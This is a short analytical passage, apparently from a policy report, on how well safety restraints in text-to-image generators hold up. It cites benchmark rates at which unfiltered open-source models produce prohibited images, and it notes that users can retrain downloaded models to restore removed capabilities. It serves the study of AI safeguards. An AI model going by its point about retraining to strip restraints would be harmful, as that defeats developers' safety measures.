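Restraints built into a model remain when users download it. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, eight open-source generators without added filters produced prohibited pictures for 77% to 92% of plain sensitive prompts. One of them, PixArt, did so for only 20.8% of explicit sexual prompts, which suggests that its developers deliberately limited such content. It still did so for 92.8% of prompts about weapons and conflict. The 77% to 92% range may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on two of the eight generators. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to restore what its developers removed.

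This limits what a commercial service can achieve by raising an attacker's costs. If a downloaded model's pictures are good enough for the attacker's purpose, stricter filters on commercial services will mostly change which software the attacker uses. Those filters matter more when the commercial generator is better than the downloaded one. Villa and colleagues point out that commercial services offer convincing pictures to people who lack the hardware or skill to produce them on their own.
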